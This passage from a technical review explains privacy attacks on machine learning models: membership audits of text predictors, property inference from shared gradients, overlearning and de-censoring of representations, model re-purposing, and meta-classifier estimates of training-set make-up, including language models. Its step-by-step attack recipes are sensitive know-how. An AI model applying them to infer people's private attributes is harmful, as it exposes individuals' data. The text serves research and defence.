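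Precision and AUC stayed high, so members still tended to score above non-members. The threshold was again the problem, because the classifier had learned from shadow users whose texts were either all in the training set or all outside it. An auditor who expects some of the texts to be unused could build shadow examples with the same mix of used and unused texts, though Song and Shmatikov didn't test this.

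The result suggests that the audit mainly detects particular texts rather than a person's general writing style. If style had been enough, the speakers' unused sentences should have helped to identify them. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) credits the audit as the first user-level attack on generative text models, but objects that it assumes access to the exact training texts. The paper presents a test that needs only other writing by the same person.

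Song and Shmatikov also garbled Reddit comments by machine-translating them into Japanese and back into English. In one example, a comment about adults who treat themselves to sugary snacks and soda came back with the phrase "your big fat candy and and handling of grief". Audits that used the garbled comments were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and found very few members, but the AUC was still around 0.8. Some of the original words and phrases survive translation, apparently enough to affect the ranks, but the classifier had trained on clean text and its threshold didn't suit the garbled comments.

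### Why ranks reveal what accuracy hides

All three target models appeared to generalise well. The Reddit model was slightly more accurate on new text (20.6%) than on its training text (18.4%), and the dialogue model's accuracy was 28.3% on training text and 26.4% on new text. An audit with no access to the models' probabilities could still tell members from non-members perfectly.

Accuracy only measures how often the model ranks the true word first, so it doesn't change if training moves a word from rank 2,000 to rank 400. Song and Shmatikov found such shifts for less common words, which the models ranked much higher in sentences from the training set than in new sentences. Common words had similar ranks in both.

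Rare words hardly affect the usual measures of performance because they appear so seldom in running text. The most common fifth of the vocabulary made up 87% of all words in the Reddit training set, 90% in the TED talks and 93% in the film scripts. A model that predicts these common words about as well in new text as in its training text will have similar average results on both.

The training objective encourages a model to memorise rare words. For a text $x^1, \ldots, x^l$, a word predictor tries to minimise

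$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{l} \log \Pr(x^j \mid x^1, \ldots, x^{j-1}).$$

Because of the logarithm, raising a rare word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduces the loss as much as raising a common word's from 0.1 to 1. The rare word can still be hundreds of places from the top of the list afterwards. Song and Shmatikov suggested that the models learn general patterns for common words and store specific sequences for rare ones. *The Secret Sharer*, a 2018 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, had already shown that text models memorise random strings such as credit card numbers. Song and Shmatikov extended this finding to ordinary sentences of the kind a model is supposed to learn from.

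Perplexity, the other measure Song and Shmatikov reported, weakens their claim that the target models weren't overfitted. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss per word in bits, and lower is better. It rose from 102 on training text to 113 on new text for Reddit, from 46 to 61 for films, and from 6.4 to 10.3 for TED talks. Song and Shmatikov considered these gaps, the largest of which was about 15, relatively small. But perplexity is an exponential measure, so ratios are more informative than differences. The TED translation model's perplexity was 62% higher on new text, or about 0.7 more bits of loss per word. At least this model had some ordinary overfitting, which was mostly not visible in its accuracy.

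Song and Shmatikov looked for memorisation inside the models using ablation, which means switching off some of a network's internal units. Earlier research on other networks had found that doing this at random reduces performance more if the network has memorised its training data. They retrained the Reddit and TED models without dropout, a method that switches off units during training, because it would have made the models less sensitive to ablation. They then set a random share of each model's internal values to zero and measured how well it predicted its training text. With nothing switched off, accuracy was similar for the most common 10% of words and for the rest. As they switched off more units, accuracy fell faster for the less common words.

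This suggests that predictions of rare words depend on particular units, as one would expect if the model had memorised them. Song and Shmatikov called the evidence preliminary. Another possible explanation is that the model ranks rare words first by a smaller margin, so less damage is needed to change the prediction.

More recent evidence comes from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which compared fine-tuned models with the originals and checked at each position whether fine-tuning had improved the true word's rank. One test used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Where the model's top guess was wrong, the true word's rank improved at 69% of positions in training texts and 52% in other texts. Where the top guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%. The gap between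 training texts and other texts was therefore about four times as large where the guess was wrong. The same pattern appeared in a larger language model and in a model for computer code.

If the model gives the true word a probability $p$, one training step pushes up that word's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Only words in the training texts get this push directly. The model often guesses wrong on rare words, though also on some common ones, so this explanation fits what Song and Shmatikov saw in their much smaller networks.

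### Many users, and differential privacy

The audit becomes less reliable as the training set grows. For Reddit models trained on fewer than 1,000 users, Song and Shmatikov reported scores of about 0.95 on all measures. With 4,000 users, the AUC was still around 0.9, but precision fell below 0.8. With 10,000 users, precision and accuracy were below 0.7.

These figures come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. If only one in 100 people who ran the audit had contributed to the training set, a precision of 0.7 would fall to about one correct flag in 43, so a flag would be poor evidence for a complaint against a company.

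Song and Shmatikov expected the audit to fail on models trained on dozens or hundreds of thousands of users, and they acknowledged that some commercial models already had millions. But they noted that many advanced models of the time were trained on fewer than 10,000 users, and that an auditor who could see inside a model might do better. Morris and colleagues later measured a similar decline for single texts, using a simple loss threshold on models of the GPT-2 type. For a model with 124 million parameters, the attack's score fell from 0.98 with 1.5 million training texts to 0.53 with 13.6 million, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They attribute the decline to the model's limited capacity, because a larger training set leaves less room to memorise each text.

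The audit also failed against differential privacy applied to whole users. When Song and Shmatikov trained a word predictor with this protection on text from 5,000 Reddit users, at $\varepsilon = 4.129$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the audit's scores were all close to 0.5. The number of users can't explain this, since the audit still had an AUC of about 0.9 against a model trained without this protection on 4,000 users.

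The differential privacy guarantee doesn't fully explain the audit's failure either. With these parameters, the share of members an attack correctly identifies can be up to $e^{4.129} \approx 62$ times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus a negligible amount. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% could therefore still find 62% of members without breaking the guarantee. This audit failed in the test, but a stronger one might have succeeded.

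Privacy also made the model less accurate. It predicted the next word correctly 15% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on only 100 users. When the true word came from the rarer half of the vocabulary, the model ranked it around 3,000th out of 5,000 on average, in both training texts and new texts. Because the model almost always predicted common words, its rankings of rare words showed little difference for the audit to detect. Song and Shmatikov doubted that such a model had learned much that generalises.

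Song and Shmatikov estimated that developers needed at least 10,000 users to train a reasonably accurate model with this kind of privacy. Their audit became unreliable at about that number of users even without this protection. So most of the models it could audit well had too few users to be protected this way without a serious loss of accuracy.

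## How does auxiliary data expose attributes a model was never trained to predict?

Song and Shmatikov's audit could show people whether a company had trained a model on their writing, but the auditor needed a copy of that writing. Auxiliary data can also reveal facts about data the attacker has never seen, if the attacker has some of the numbers a model computed from that data. These numbers may come from the updates that participants exchange while training a model together, or from the inner layers of a finished model.

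### Reading properties from shared updates

In 2019, Melis and colleagues published attacks on collaborative learning, which would let hospitals, for example, train a shared model to predict patients' survival without showing one another their records. In the simplest version of collaborative learning, each participant downloads the current model and uses a small batch of its own data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch. A server adds up the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

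The attacker is one of the participants. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters after round $t$, and $\Delta\theta_t^{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's own contribution, then the others contributed

$$g_{\text{obs}} = (\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}) - \Delta\theta_t^{\text{adv}}.$$

With two participants, this is the other one's update from a single batch. With more, it is the sum of several updates. The attacker learns to recognise a property in it as follows:

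1. Gather auxiliary data with the property, such as photographs of people in sunglasses, and without it. The data must come from the same main-task class as the other participants' data, but can otherwise be unrelated.
2. In each round, compute the current model's gradient on a batch with the property and on a batch without it, and label the two gradients.
3. After enough rounds, train an attack model on the labelled gradients.
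4. Give the attack model the observed update from each round. To judge a participant's whole dataset, average the scores over all rounds.

The attacker can compute these gradients on the real shared model, so there is no need for shadow models.

Gradients carry this information because of how networks compute them. If a layer multiplies its input features $h_l$ by a matrix of weights $W_l$ to get $h_{l+1}$, the gradient of the loss $L$ for those weights is

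$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l+1}}\, h_l^{\top},$$

so the features of the private data are one of its two factors. Text is even more exposed. A text model keeps a separate list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and a batch changes only the lists for the words it contains. The attacker can therefore see which words were in the batch, or which places, if the model learns from people's movements. On Foursquare check-ins, testing whether all of a person's places occurred in some batch found every member. Its precision was 0.99 with batches of 100 people and 0.62 with batches of 2,000.

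Melis and colleagues tested property inference on 13,233 photographs of faces, using a model whose main task was to predict gender. The attack identified batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0 and of Asian people with an AUC of 0.93, although neither label correlated much with gender. The AUC for sunglasses was 1.0. These tests were easy because either all the photographs in a batch had the property or none did. In a harder test, the attacker looked for a particular person who appeared in half of a batch's photographs, and the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. Against a model that predicted Yelp review scores, the attack recognised each author with an AUC above 0.95, even when that author had written only 30% of the reviews in the batch.

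The attack can also show when a property appears. Melis and colleagues included photographs of one person only in certain rounds, and the attack model's scores were high in those rounds and low in the others. If the photographs first appear just after a new participant joins, the attacker can infer that they probably belong to that participant. Otherwise it can be hard to trace a property to one participant, because the attacker sees only the sum of the updates.

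The attack weakens as the group grows. With photographs, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined with more, though some Yelp authors were easy to recognise even among 30. Melis and colleagues also attacked federated learning, in which each participant trains on all of its data before the server averages the resulting models. With three or five participants, the attack detected two people's faces but failed on two others, even though the target appeared in 80% of one participant's photographs. Some federated systems have thousands or millions of users, far more than these tests included.

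*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers property inference a minor privacy risk because a general property of a dataset doesn't concern any particular person. It says the risk may be greater in federated learning, where a client's data may come from one person or a few. The tests with faces and authors are close to this case. But to look for a particular person, the attacker needs other photographs of that person or other texts by the same author, which are harder to get than photographs of strangers wearing sunglasses.

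### Making the shared model leak more

The attacker can also influence what the shared model learns. In the active version of the attack, the attacker adds a second output to a local copy of the model and trains the copy to predict both the main label $y$ and the property $p$. The joint loss is

$$L_{\text{mt}} = \alpha\, L(x, y; \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x, p; \theta).$$

The attacker sends the resulting updates to the server, as any other participant would. These updates push the shared model to represent data with the property differently from data without it, which also makes it easier to tell which of the other participants' gradients came from data with the property.

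Melis and colleagues tested the active attack on a gender classifier, looking for one person who made up half the photographs in a single batch. The AUC rose with $\alpha$. In the printed formula, $\alpha$ is the weight of the main task, but the experiment treats $\alpha = 0$ as the passive attack, so in the experiment $\alpha$ must be the weight of the property. The attack would be hard to notice because the attacker follows the protocol throughout and sends no malformed messages.

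*What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a short workshop abstract, attributes such leaks to spare capacity. A model with more parameters than its main task needs can form a separate internal representation for a hidden task without losing accuracy on the main one.

The defences that Melis and colleagues tried did little. On student reviews, the attack inferred the reviewer's region with an AUC of 0.93, which fell only to 0.84 when participants shared just 10% of each update. Dropout made the attack stronger, perhaps because switching off units at random makes the remaining features more informative. Participant-level differential privacy would limit the attack in theory, but it needs more noise when there are fewer participants, and with up to 30 participants the gender classifier failed to train.

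Melis and colleagues also plotted the gender classifier's features. Photographs grouped by race in the lower layers and by gender only in a higher layer. If a model separates faces by race as a step toward separating them by gender, its representations should reveal race even after training ends.

### Overlearning in finished models

Song and Shmatikov tested this in their 2020 paper on overlearning, their term for when a model learns to recognise attributes that its training objective doesn't require. They considered a model split between a phone and a server, which other researchers had proposed to protect privacy. The phone runs the first layers on a user's photograph and sends only the representation to the server, which completes the prediction. The attacker sees the representation but not the photograph.

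The model consists of an encoder $E$, which turns an input $x$ into a representation $z = E(x)$, and a classifier $C$, which turns $z$ into a prediction. The attacker needs auxiliary pairs $(x, s)$, where $s$ is the sensitive attribute, and a way to run inputs through $E$, but doesn't need to see inside it. The attacker trains an attack model on the pairs $(E(x), s)$ and applies it to the observed representation $z^*$ of the hidden input. The attack doesn't need a shadow model. A correct guess reveals something about the user who submitted the input, not about the training set.

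Song and Shmatikov used 80% of each dataset to train the target and 20% to test the attack. The auxiliary set was half the size of the training data, about 9,000 labelled faces in the race test, which is a lot for an attacker to have. The attack model was a small neural network that used the representation from the target's last layer before the output. "Guessing" in the table means always choosing the most common answer.

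| Dataset | Main task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Mortality risk | Age, in nine bands | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% |
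| PIPA | Identity | Whether two faces are from one photo | 68.50% | 87.95% |

The attack did better than guessing on every dataset, most clearly when inferring identity. The attacker could pick the right person out of 500 a third of the time, using representations from a model trained only to tell men from women.

Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as uncorrelated with the main tasks, and report values below 0.15 for all of them on Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1. The value for race and gender is 0.035. But the value of 0.044 for identity and gender is wrong. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, so identity determines gender and the correct value is 1. Places365 has the same problem, since the type of scene determines whether it is indoors. Still, the correlation explains little of the result on identity, because an attacker who knew only the gender and always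 named the most photographed person of that gender would be right at most 2.84% of the time.

The attack also worked for races absent from the target's training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then inferred which of four races new faces belonged to. Accuracy was 61.95% when the classifier had trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian faces, almost as high as with the original classifier. The auxiliary data in these tests had to include races missing from the target's training set, so the two distributions must have differed. Song and Shmatikov report no test of their claim that the auxiliary data and the hidden input can come from different datasets. They also report no attack on an untrained network, which would help to show whether the attack depends on what the model learned or merely infers race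 from details of the photograph that any network would preserve.

To investigate the cause, Song and Shmatikov trained one network to predict gender and another to predict race or identity, then measured how similar the networks' layers were. The lower layers learned very similar features early in training. Song and Shmatikov conjectured that varied data makes a network learn general features even for a simple task. In support, they found that a gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on as many photographs of 50 people.

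The same attack works on recent medical models. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five public encoders, whose representations a hospital might release in place of the scans. None of the encoders had trained on the scans in the test. With labelled scans of other patients as auxiliary data, the attack inferred a patient's recorded sex with up to 90.9% accuracy on one dataset and 95.5% on another, where guessing would give 50%. But the datasets had only 150 and 69 patients. The auxiliary scans also came from the same dataset as the scans under attack, so an attacker with scans from another hospital might do worse.

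### Censoring a representation, and undoing it

A developer who knows which attribute to protect can train the model to hide it, which researchers call censoring. In adversarial censoring, a second network, the discriminator $D$, tries to predict $s$ from the representation during training. The encoder learns to make the discriminator fail while still allowing the classifier to predict the main label:

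$$\min_{E,C}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \log p_D(s \mid z) - \log p_C(y \mid z)\big].$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. Information-theoretic censoring instead trains the model to maximise

$$I(z, y) - \beta\, I(z, x) - \lambda\, I(z, s),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The representation should reveal a lot about the main label, but little about the attribute or about the input in general.

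Censoring may hide an attribute from one discriminator without removing it from the representation. Song and Shmatikov therefore designed a de-censoring attack, which converts a censored representation into a form that is easier to read:

1. Train an auxiliary model on the auxiliary data to predict $s$ directly from $x$. One of its inner layers gives an uncensored representation, $z_{\text{aux}}$.
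2. Compute both $z$ and $z_{\text{aux}}$ for each auxiliary input, and train a small network $T$ to turn one into the other by minimising $\lVert T(z) - z_{\text{aux}} \rVert_2^2$.
3. At the same time, train an attack model to predict $s$ from $T(z)$.
4. For an observed representation $z^*$, predict the attribute from $T(z^*)$.

The table shows the results for adversarial censoring. Song and Shmatikov report no de-censoring result for PIPA.

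| Dataset | Main task, uncensored | Main task, censored | Attack, uncensored | Attack, censored | Attack, de-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 84.33% | 80.16% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 32.55% |
| UTKFace | 90.38% | 90.15% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% |
| FaceScrub | 98.77% | 97.90% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 40.37% |
| Places365 | 91.41% | 90.84% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% |
| Tweets | 76.22% | 57.97% | 38.46% | 34.27% | 36.55% |
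| Yelp reviews | 57.81% | 56.79% | 33.09% | 27.32% | 31.36% |
| PIPA | 77.34% | 52.02% | 87.95% | 69.96% | – |

Adversarial censoring hardly affected the attack on medical records. On PIPA it reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing, but the model also lost a third of its accuracy on the main task. Stronger censoring (a higher $\gamma$) damaged the main task on FaceScrub and the tweets but barely affected the attack, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attack more accurate. An earlier study had reported better protection, but it tested the censored representations with logistic regression, a weaker attack model than the discriminator used in training.

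De-censoring recovered much of the lost accuracy on UTKFace and Yelp but made almost no difference on the medical records. On FaceScrub it added about ten percentage points (the paper prints 12.24, but its own figures give 10.14). The resulting accuracy was higher than that of the original attack on uncensored representations, so the conversion must do more than undo the censoring. It may be a stronger attack, which would also explain part of the recovery on the other datasets.

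Information-theoretic censoring gave mixed results. On PIPA, it cut the model's accuracy on its main task to 29.64%, while the attack was still 82.02% accurate. On Places365, it nearly succeeded. The attack's accuracy fell from 31.03% to 2.29%, and de-censoring raised it only to 3.10%, while the model lost less than two points of accuracy on its main task. The Places365 result doesn't fit Song and Shmatikov's general conclusion that censoring can't suppress what a model has overlearned. But a developer can only censor attributes that occur in the training data, and the tests on single races showed that a model may also reveal attributes that don't occur there.

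More recent work on language models found that censoring one representation can leave another exposed. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes and used adversarial censoring to hide the patient's recorded race. There were five equally common categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After censoring, an attack on the vector for the last piece of text in the prompt was right 20.3% to 20.6% of the time, depending on the attack model. An attack on the average of the vectors for the whole prompt, which the censoring hadn't targeted, was right 27% to 33% of the time. A hospital that restricts access to its notes might still store a vector computed from each one for searching or monitoring.

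Censoring had only modest success even on the targeted vector, since the attack was right just 21.9% to 23.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning without censoring. That success also didn't last, as the attack was right nearly 23% of the time after another 800 training steps. When the same team censored the average vector instead, the attack on it was still right about 31% of the time at best.

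### Turning a model to a new purpose

Someone who has the whole model can also re-purpose it to predict the sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov kept the target model's trained lower layers, attached a new classifier, and fine-tuned the result on a small dataset labelled with the attribute. They then compared its accuracy with that of a model trained from scratch on the same dataset.

Re-purposing helped most with tweets and faces. With a dataset 2% as large as the original training set, the re-purposed model was 13 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch at naming a tweet's author, and 7 points more accurate at naming the person in a photograph. With 10%, the gains were about 7 and 9 points. For race, the gains ranged from 0.25 to 4.72 points. On the medical records, re-purposing made almost no difference. The model trained from scratch was slightly better at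 three of the five sizes tested, although the paper states that re-purposed models were always more accurate.

The gains on Places365 and PIPA are harder to interpret because Song and Shmatikov built both models on layers already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of labelled photographs. Some of the useful features may have come from that training rather than from overlearning on a simple task.

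Previous studies had censored only a model's highest layer, which doesn't stop re-purposing because the attacker can use a lower one. When Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the FaceScrub model at $\gamma = 0.5$, the version re-purposed from the third layer still beat training from scratch by 7.42 points. Censoring the first layer at the same strength removed almost all of this advantage and lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by 1.66 points. Censoring the first layer at $\gamma = 1$ lowered it by 45 points, which reduced the classifier to guessing.

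Re-purposing models is a problem for data-protection law. The GDPR requires companies to disclose their purposes for collecting people's data. But a company can delete the data and keep the model, and someone can later adapt the model to an undisclosed purpose. Song and Shmatikov suggested that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, so that no set of features would reveal the gender of a face but not its race. They concluded that regulators should focus on how people apply models rather than on what the models learn.

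*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) later gave this suggestion some theoretical support. It proves that when the main label is inherently uncertain given the input, any representation useful for predicting it must also leak information about other attributes. This doesn't mean that every attribute must leak. If race and gender are independent, for example, a representation containing only a person's gender would reveal nothing about race.

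### Does the attacker need real training data?

In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu and colleagues classified attackers by whether they have part of the real training set, shadow data, or no auxiliary data. Attribute inference needs one of the first two because the attacker must have labelled examples to learn from. Of the attacks they studied, only a form of model inversion that reconstructs a typical input for each class works without auxiliary data.

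They also presented attribute inference, along with membership inference and model inversion, as an attack on a model's training data. But they measured its success on test photographs that the target model had never trained on, so their results, like Song and Shmatikov's, concern what a model's representations reveal about a new input.

One target was a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained to recognise heavy make-up, an open mouth and a smile in photographs of celebrities. The attacker wanted to infer each person's gender and whether they were young or old. The attack's accuracy was 0.719 with part of the real training set and 0.726 with shadow data. The shadow set was about 43% larger, which may account for the small difference. Heavy make-up is a strong clue to gender, so gender wasn't entirely separate from the model's main task.

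Real training data gave the attacker no advantage because this attack doesn't depend on membership. A photograph's gender label is equally useful whether or not the target trained on that photograph. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the attack's accuracy and the target's overfitting or vulnerability to membership inference. Measures that reduce overfitting are therefore unlikely to help defend against the attack.

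Differentially private training gave little protection against attribute inference either. On a small network trained on the celebrity photographs, it reduced the accuracy of white-box membership inference from 0.721 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of attribute inference with shadow data only fell from 0.764 to 0.732 at $\varepsilon = 5.139$, and to 0.701 at $\varepsilon = 6.574$. The larger drop came with the weaker guarantee, so the guarantee probably wasn't responsible. Differential privacy protects training records, but it doesn't cover a photograph that someone submits later. The model's accuracy on its main task also fell, from 0.706 to 0.654 and 0.675 at the two values of $\varepsilon$, respectively.

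Liu and colleagues also tested knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. They hoped the smaller model would retain less unnecessary information. Distillation reduced membership inference somewhat, but attribute inference became slightly more accurate in all four tests, by 0.004 to 0.050.

### Combining attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, used property inference to prepare for attribute inference. Their attacker estimates what share of the target's training set has the attribute, then uses the estimate to choose a balanced auxiliary set. They tested three networks on three image datasets. In three of the nine cases, attribute inference alone had an accuracy of 0.500, no better than guessing, while the combined attack reached between 0.872 and 0.921. In the other six,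 the combined attack raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.084.

The three large gains may have a simpler explanation. In each case, the plain attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.667. An attack gets this score on a balanced test if it predicts that every input has the attribute, and a model trained on lopsided data can easily end up doing this. But attackers know the labels of their own auxiliary data and can balance it without estimating anything about the target's training set. The main comparison doesn't include an attacker who does this, so it can't show how much property inference contributed. Property inference also required a lot of extra computation, since the attacker trained 1,000 shadow models to make the estimate reliable.

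In *SoK*, a survey of collusion between attackers, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe how one attacker could help another infer attributes by adding malicious examples to the training set that make the model behave more differently across demographic groups. They also list overlap with the real training set as one factor that makes auxiliary data more useful. This may be true of attacks that depend on membership, but in the ML-DOCTOR tests attribute inference worked about as well without any overlap.

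## How can the make-up of a whole training set be estimated?

Property inference can reveal facts about a whole training set, such as what share of a hospital's patients had HIV or whose voices a speech company recorded, whereas an attack on the representation of one photograph reveals something about one person.

### Classifiers that classify other classifiers

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, introduced this attack three years before the first paper on shadow training. Their concern was trade secrets rather than privacy. If two companies sell speech recognisers based on the same published algorithm and one works better, the difference probably comes from the training data. A customer who takes the better product apart can read its parameters, which amounts to white-box access. The attack has five steps:

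1. Build many datasets, about half with the property of interest and half without it.
2. Train a classifier on each, using the target's algorithm.
3. Write out each classifier's parameters as lists of numbers, and label each list "property" or "no property".
4. Train a meta-classifier on the labelled lists.
5. Apply the meta-classifier to the target's parameters.

Shadow training for membership follows the same plan with different labelled examples. Ateniese and colleagues labelled a model's parameters, while Shokri and colleagues labelled a shadow model's output on one record, which requires only black-box access and gives thousands of examples per model.

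In Ateniese and colleagues' first experiment, the attacker tried to find out whether a speech recogniser had been trained only on speakers of Indian English. The recogniser had a small statistical model for each phoneme, or speech sound, and the attack described each model by 25 averages and 25 variances. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, classified 922 of 1,016 phoneme models correctly (91%). When the researchers kept only the five phonemes that differed most between Indian and other speakers, it classified 306 of 314 correctly (97%). Many of these phoneme models came from the same recogniser, so the percentages don't measure accuracy on whole recognisers.

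The second experiment targeted support vector machines that distinguished web traffic from another kind of internet traffic. Half of the 70 classifiers were trained on web traffic that went only to Google, and the other half on web traffic that never went to Google. The meta-classifier correctly classified 96% of the support vectors, the points that define such a classifier's boundary. But support vectors are themselves training records, so an attacker who has them is reading part of the training set directly.

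In both experiments, either all of the relevant data had the property or none did. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers trained on such data would probably perform badly and were unlikely to appear in a commercial product.

### Neurons in any order

Neural networks are harder to compare because many different lists of parameters describe the same network. Take a network with one hidden layer,

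$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where each row of $W_1$ holds the weights of one neuron and $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 32 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders. Two networks trained on the same data can learn similar neurons in different positions, and a meta-classifier that reads the parameters as one long list has to learn that the positions don't matter.

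Karan Ganju and colleagues solved this problem in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks Using Permutation Invariant Representations* (2018). Their meta-classifier applies the same learned function $\phi$ to the weights $w_j$ of every neuron in a layer and adds up the results:

$$L = \sum_j \phi(w_j).$$

A sum is the same in any order, so reordering the neurons does not change $L$. The meta-classifier combines these layer summaries to predict the property. Suri and Evans extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with up to eight layers. The weights within a convolutional filter correspond to positions in the image, so their order matters. Suri and Evans therefore treated only the filters as interchangeable.

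Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy at distinguishing networks trained on census records with 38% women from those trained on records with 65% women. Suri and Evans got nearly the same result when they copied the original set-up. But in that set-up the attacker's records overlapped with the target's, and changing the share of women could also change the dataset's size or label balance. Without the overlap and these other changes, accuracy fell to 62%, so most of the original success came from something other than the share of women. Accuracy was still 99.9% on an easier test, in which one dataset had no white people and the other was 87% white.

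### A game with two distributions

Suri and Evans defined the attack as a game between a trainer and an attacker. Both know a public distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and two ways of altering it, $\mathcal{G}_0$ and $\mathcal{G}_1$. For example, $\mathcal{G}_0$ might change the share of women to 50% and $\mathcal{G}_1$ to 70%. The trainer flips a coin to choose $b$, which is 0 or 1, draws a training set from $\mathcal{G}_b(\mathcal{D})$ and trains a model on it. The attacker examines the model and makes a guess, $\hat b$. The attacker's advantage is

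$$\text{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 0]\big|,$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

The difficulty of the game depends on how far apart the two distributions are, so accuracy alone says little about how much a model leaks. Suri and Evans therefore asked how many records an attacker would have to see, drawn at random from the training distribution, to do equally well. If the shares are $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$ and the attack's accuracy is $\omega$, the number is

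$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log \max\left(\dfrac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1},\ \dfrac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)}.$$

An attack that distinguishes between two possible shares with 95% accuracy reveals as much as seeing about three records if the shares are 50% and 100%, but about 42 records if they are 50% and 52%.

By this measure, most of the attacks revealed very little. Except on one dataset of X-rays, even the best attacks for estimating a group's share of the training data were less accurate than an ideal test run on two random training records.

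Suri and Evans also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the share directly, which is closer to what a real attacker would want. The table shows how far apart the shares had to be for the attacks to reach 75% accuracy in the game, and the mean squared error of the direct estimates. The last column shows the error of always answering 0.5, calculated for the shares they tested.

| Training data | Share estimated | Difference needed | Squared error | Always answering 0.5 |
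|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Women | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| Census records | White people | 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| Celebrity photographs | Women | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| Celebrity photographs | Young people | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| X-rays of hands | Women | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The estimates for race in the census records were hardly better than always giving the same answer, while those for sex in the X-rays were typically within about three percentage points of the true share. The X-ray model predicted age, and girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so sex may have had an unusually strong influence on what the model learned.

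Suri and Evans rated the direct estimates in the first four rows as equivalent to 5 to 11 leaked records, using the formula $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ divided by the squared error, where $\alpha$ is the true share. This formula makes the attacks look stronger than they were, because an attacker who always answered 0.5 would score about 8 on average over shares from 0.1 to 0.9, even excluding 0.5.

The attacks can also estimate properties other than proportions. In a network of citations between papers, the meta-classifier estimated the average number of links per paper, which ranged from 9 to 17, with a mean squared error of 0.39. Attacks can work much better when the attacker's data overlaps with the trainer's. In a test on computer networks that contained hijacked machines, the attack inferred how tightly the networks clustered almost perfectly when the attacker and the trainer drew on the same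 pool of data. With separate data, the meta-classifier was right about 51% of the time, and the best simple attack 63%.

An attacker who can contribute to the training set can make the property easier to detect, a variant that Melissa Chase and colleagues studied in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021). For example, an attacker might send a company 1,000 emails with a negative tone that its spam filter learns as spam. If the company has only 500 genuine negative emails, the filter will tend to treat negative emails as spam, but if the company has 5,000, they outnumber the planted ones and the filter will tend not to. The attacker can then test the filter with a few borderline emails to find out which case applies.

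### Estimating a share from generated text

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, applied the attack to large language models with a benchmark called PropInfer. They fine-tuned models on ChatDoctor, a collection of written patient-doctor dialogues, and tried to estimate the share of female patients. Companies often fine-tune public models on private data, and a clinic might not want outsiders to learn the make-up of its patient population.

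The dialogues rarely come with a label for the patient's gender, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer it from clues such as "my daughter" or a mention of pregnancy. They removed the unclear dialogues, which left 29,791. About half were available for the target models, and the rest went to the attacker. Each target model was trained on 6,500 dialogues, of which 30%, 50% or 70% had a female patient. Three datasets for each percentage gave nine target models for each of three base models (Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3).

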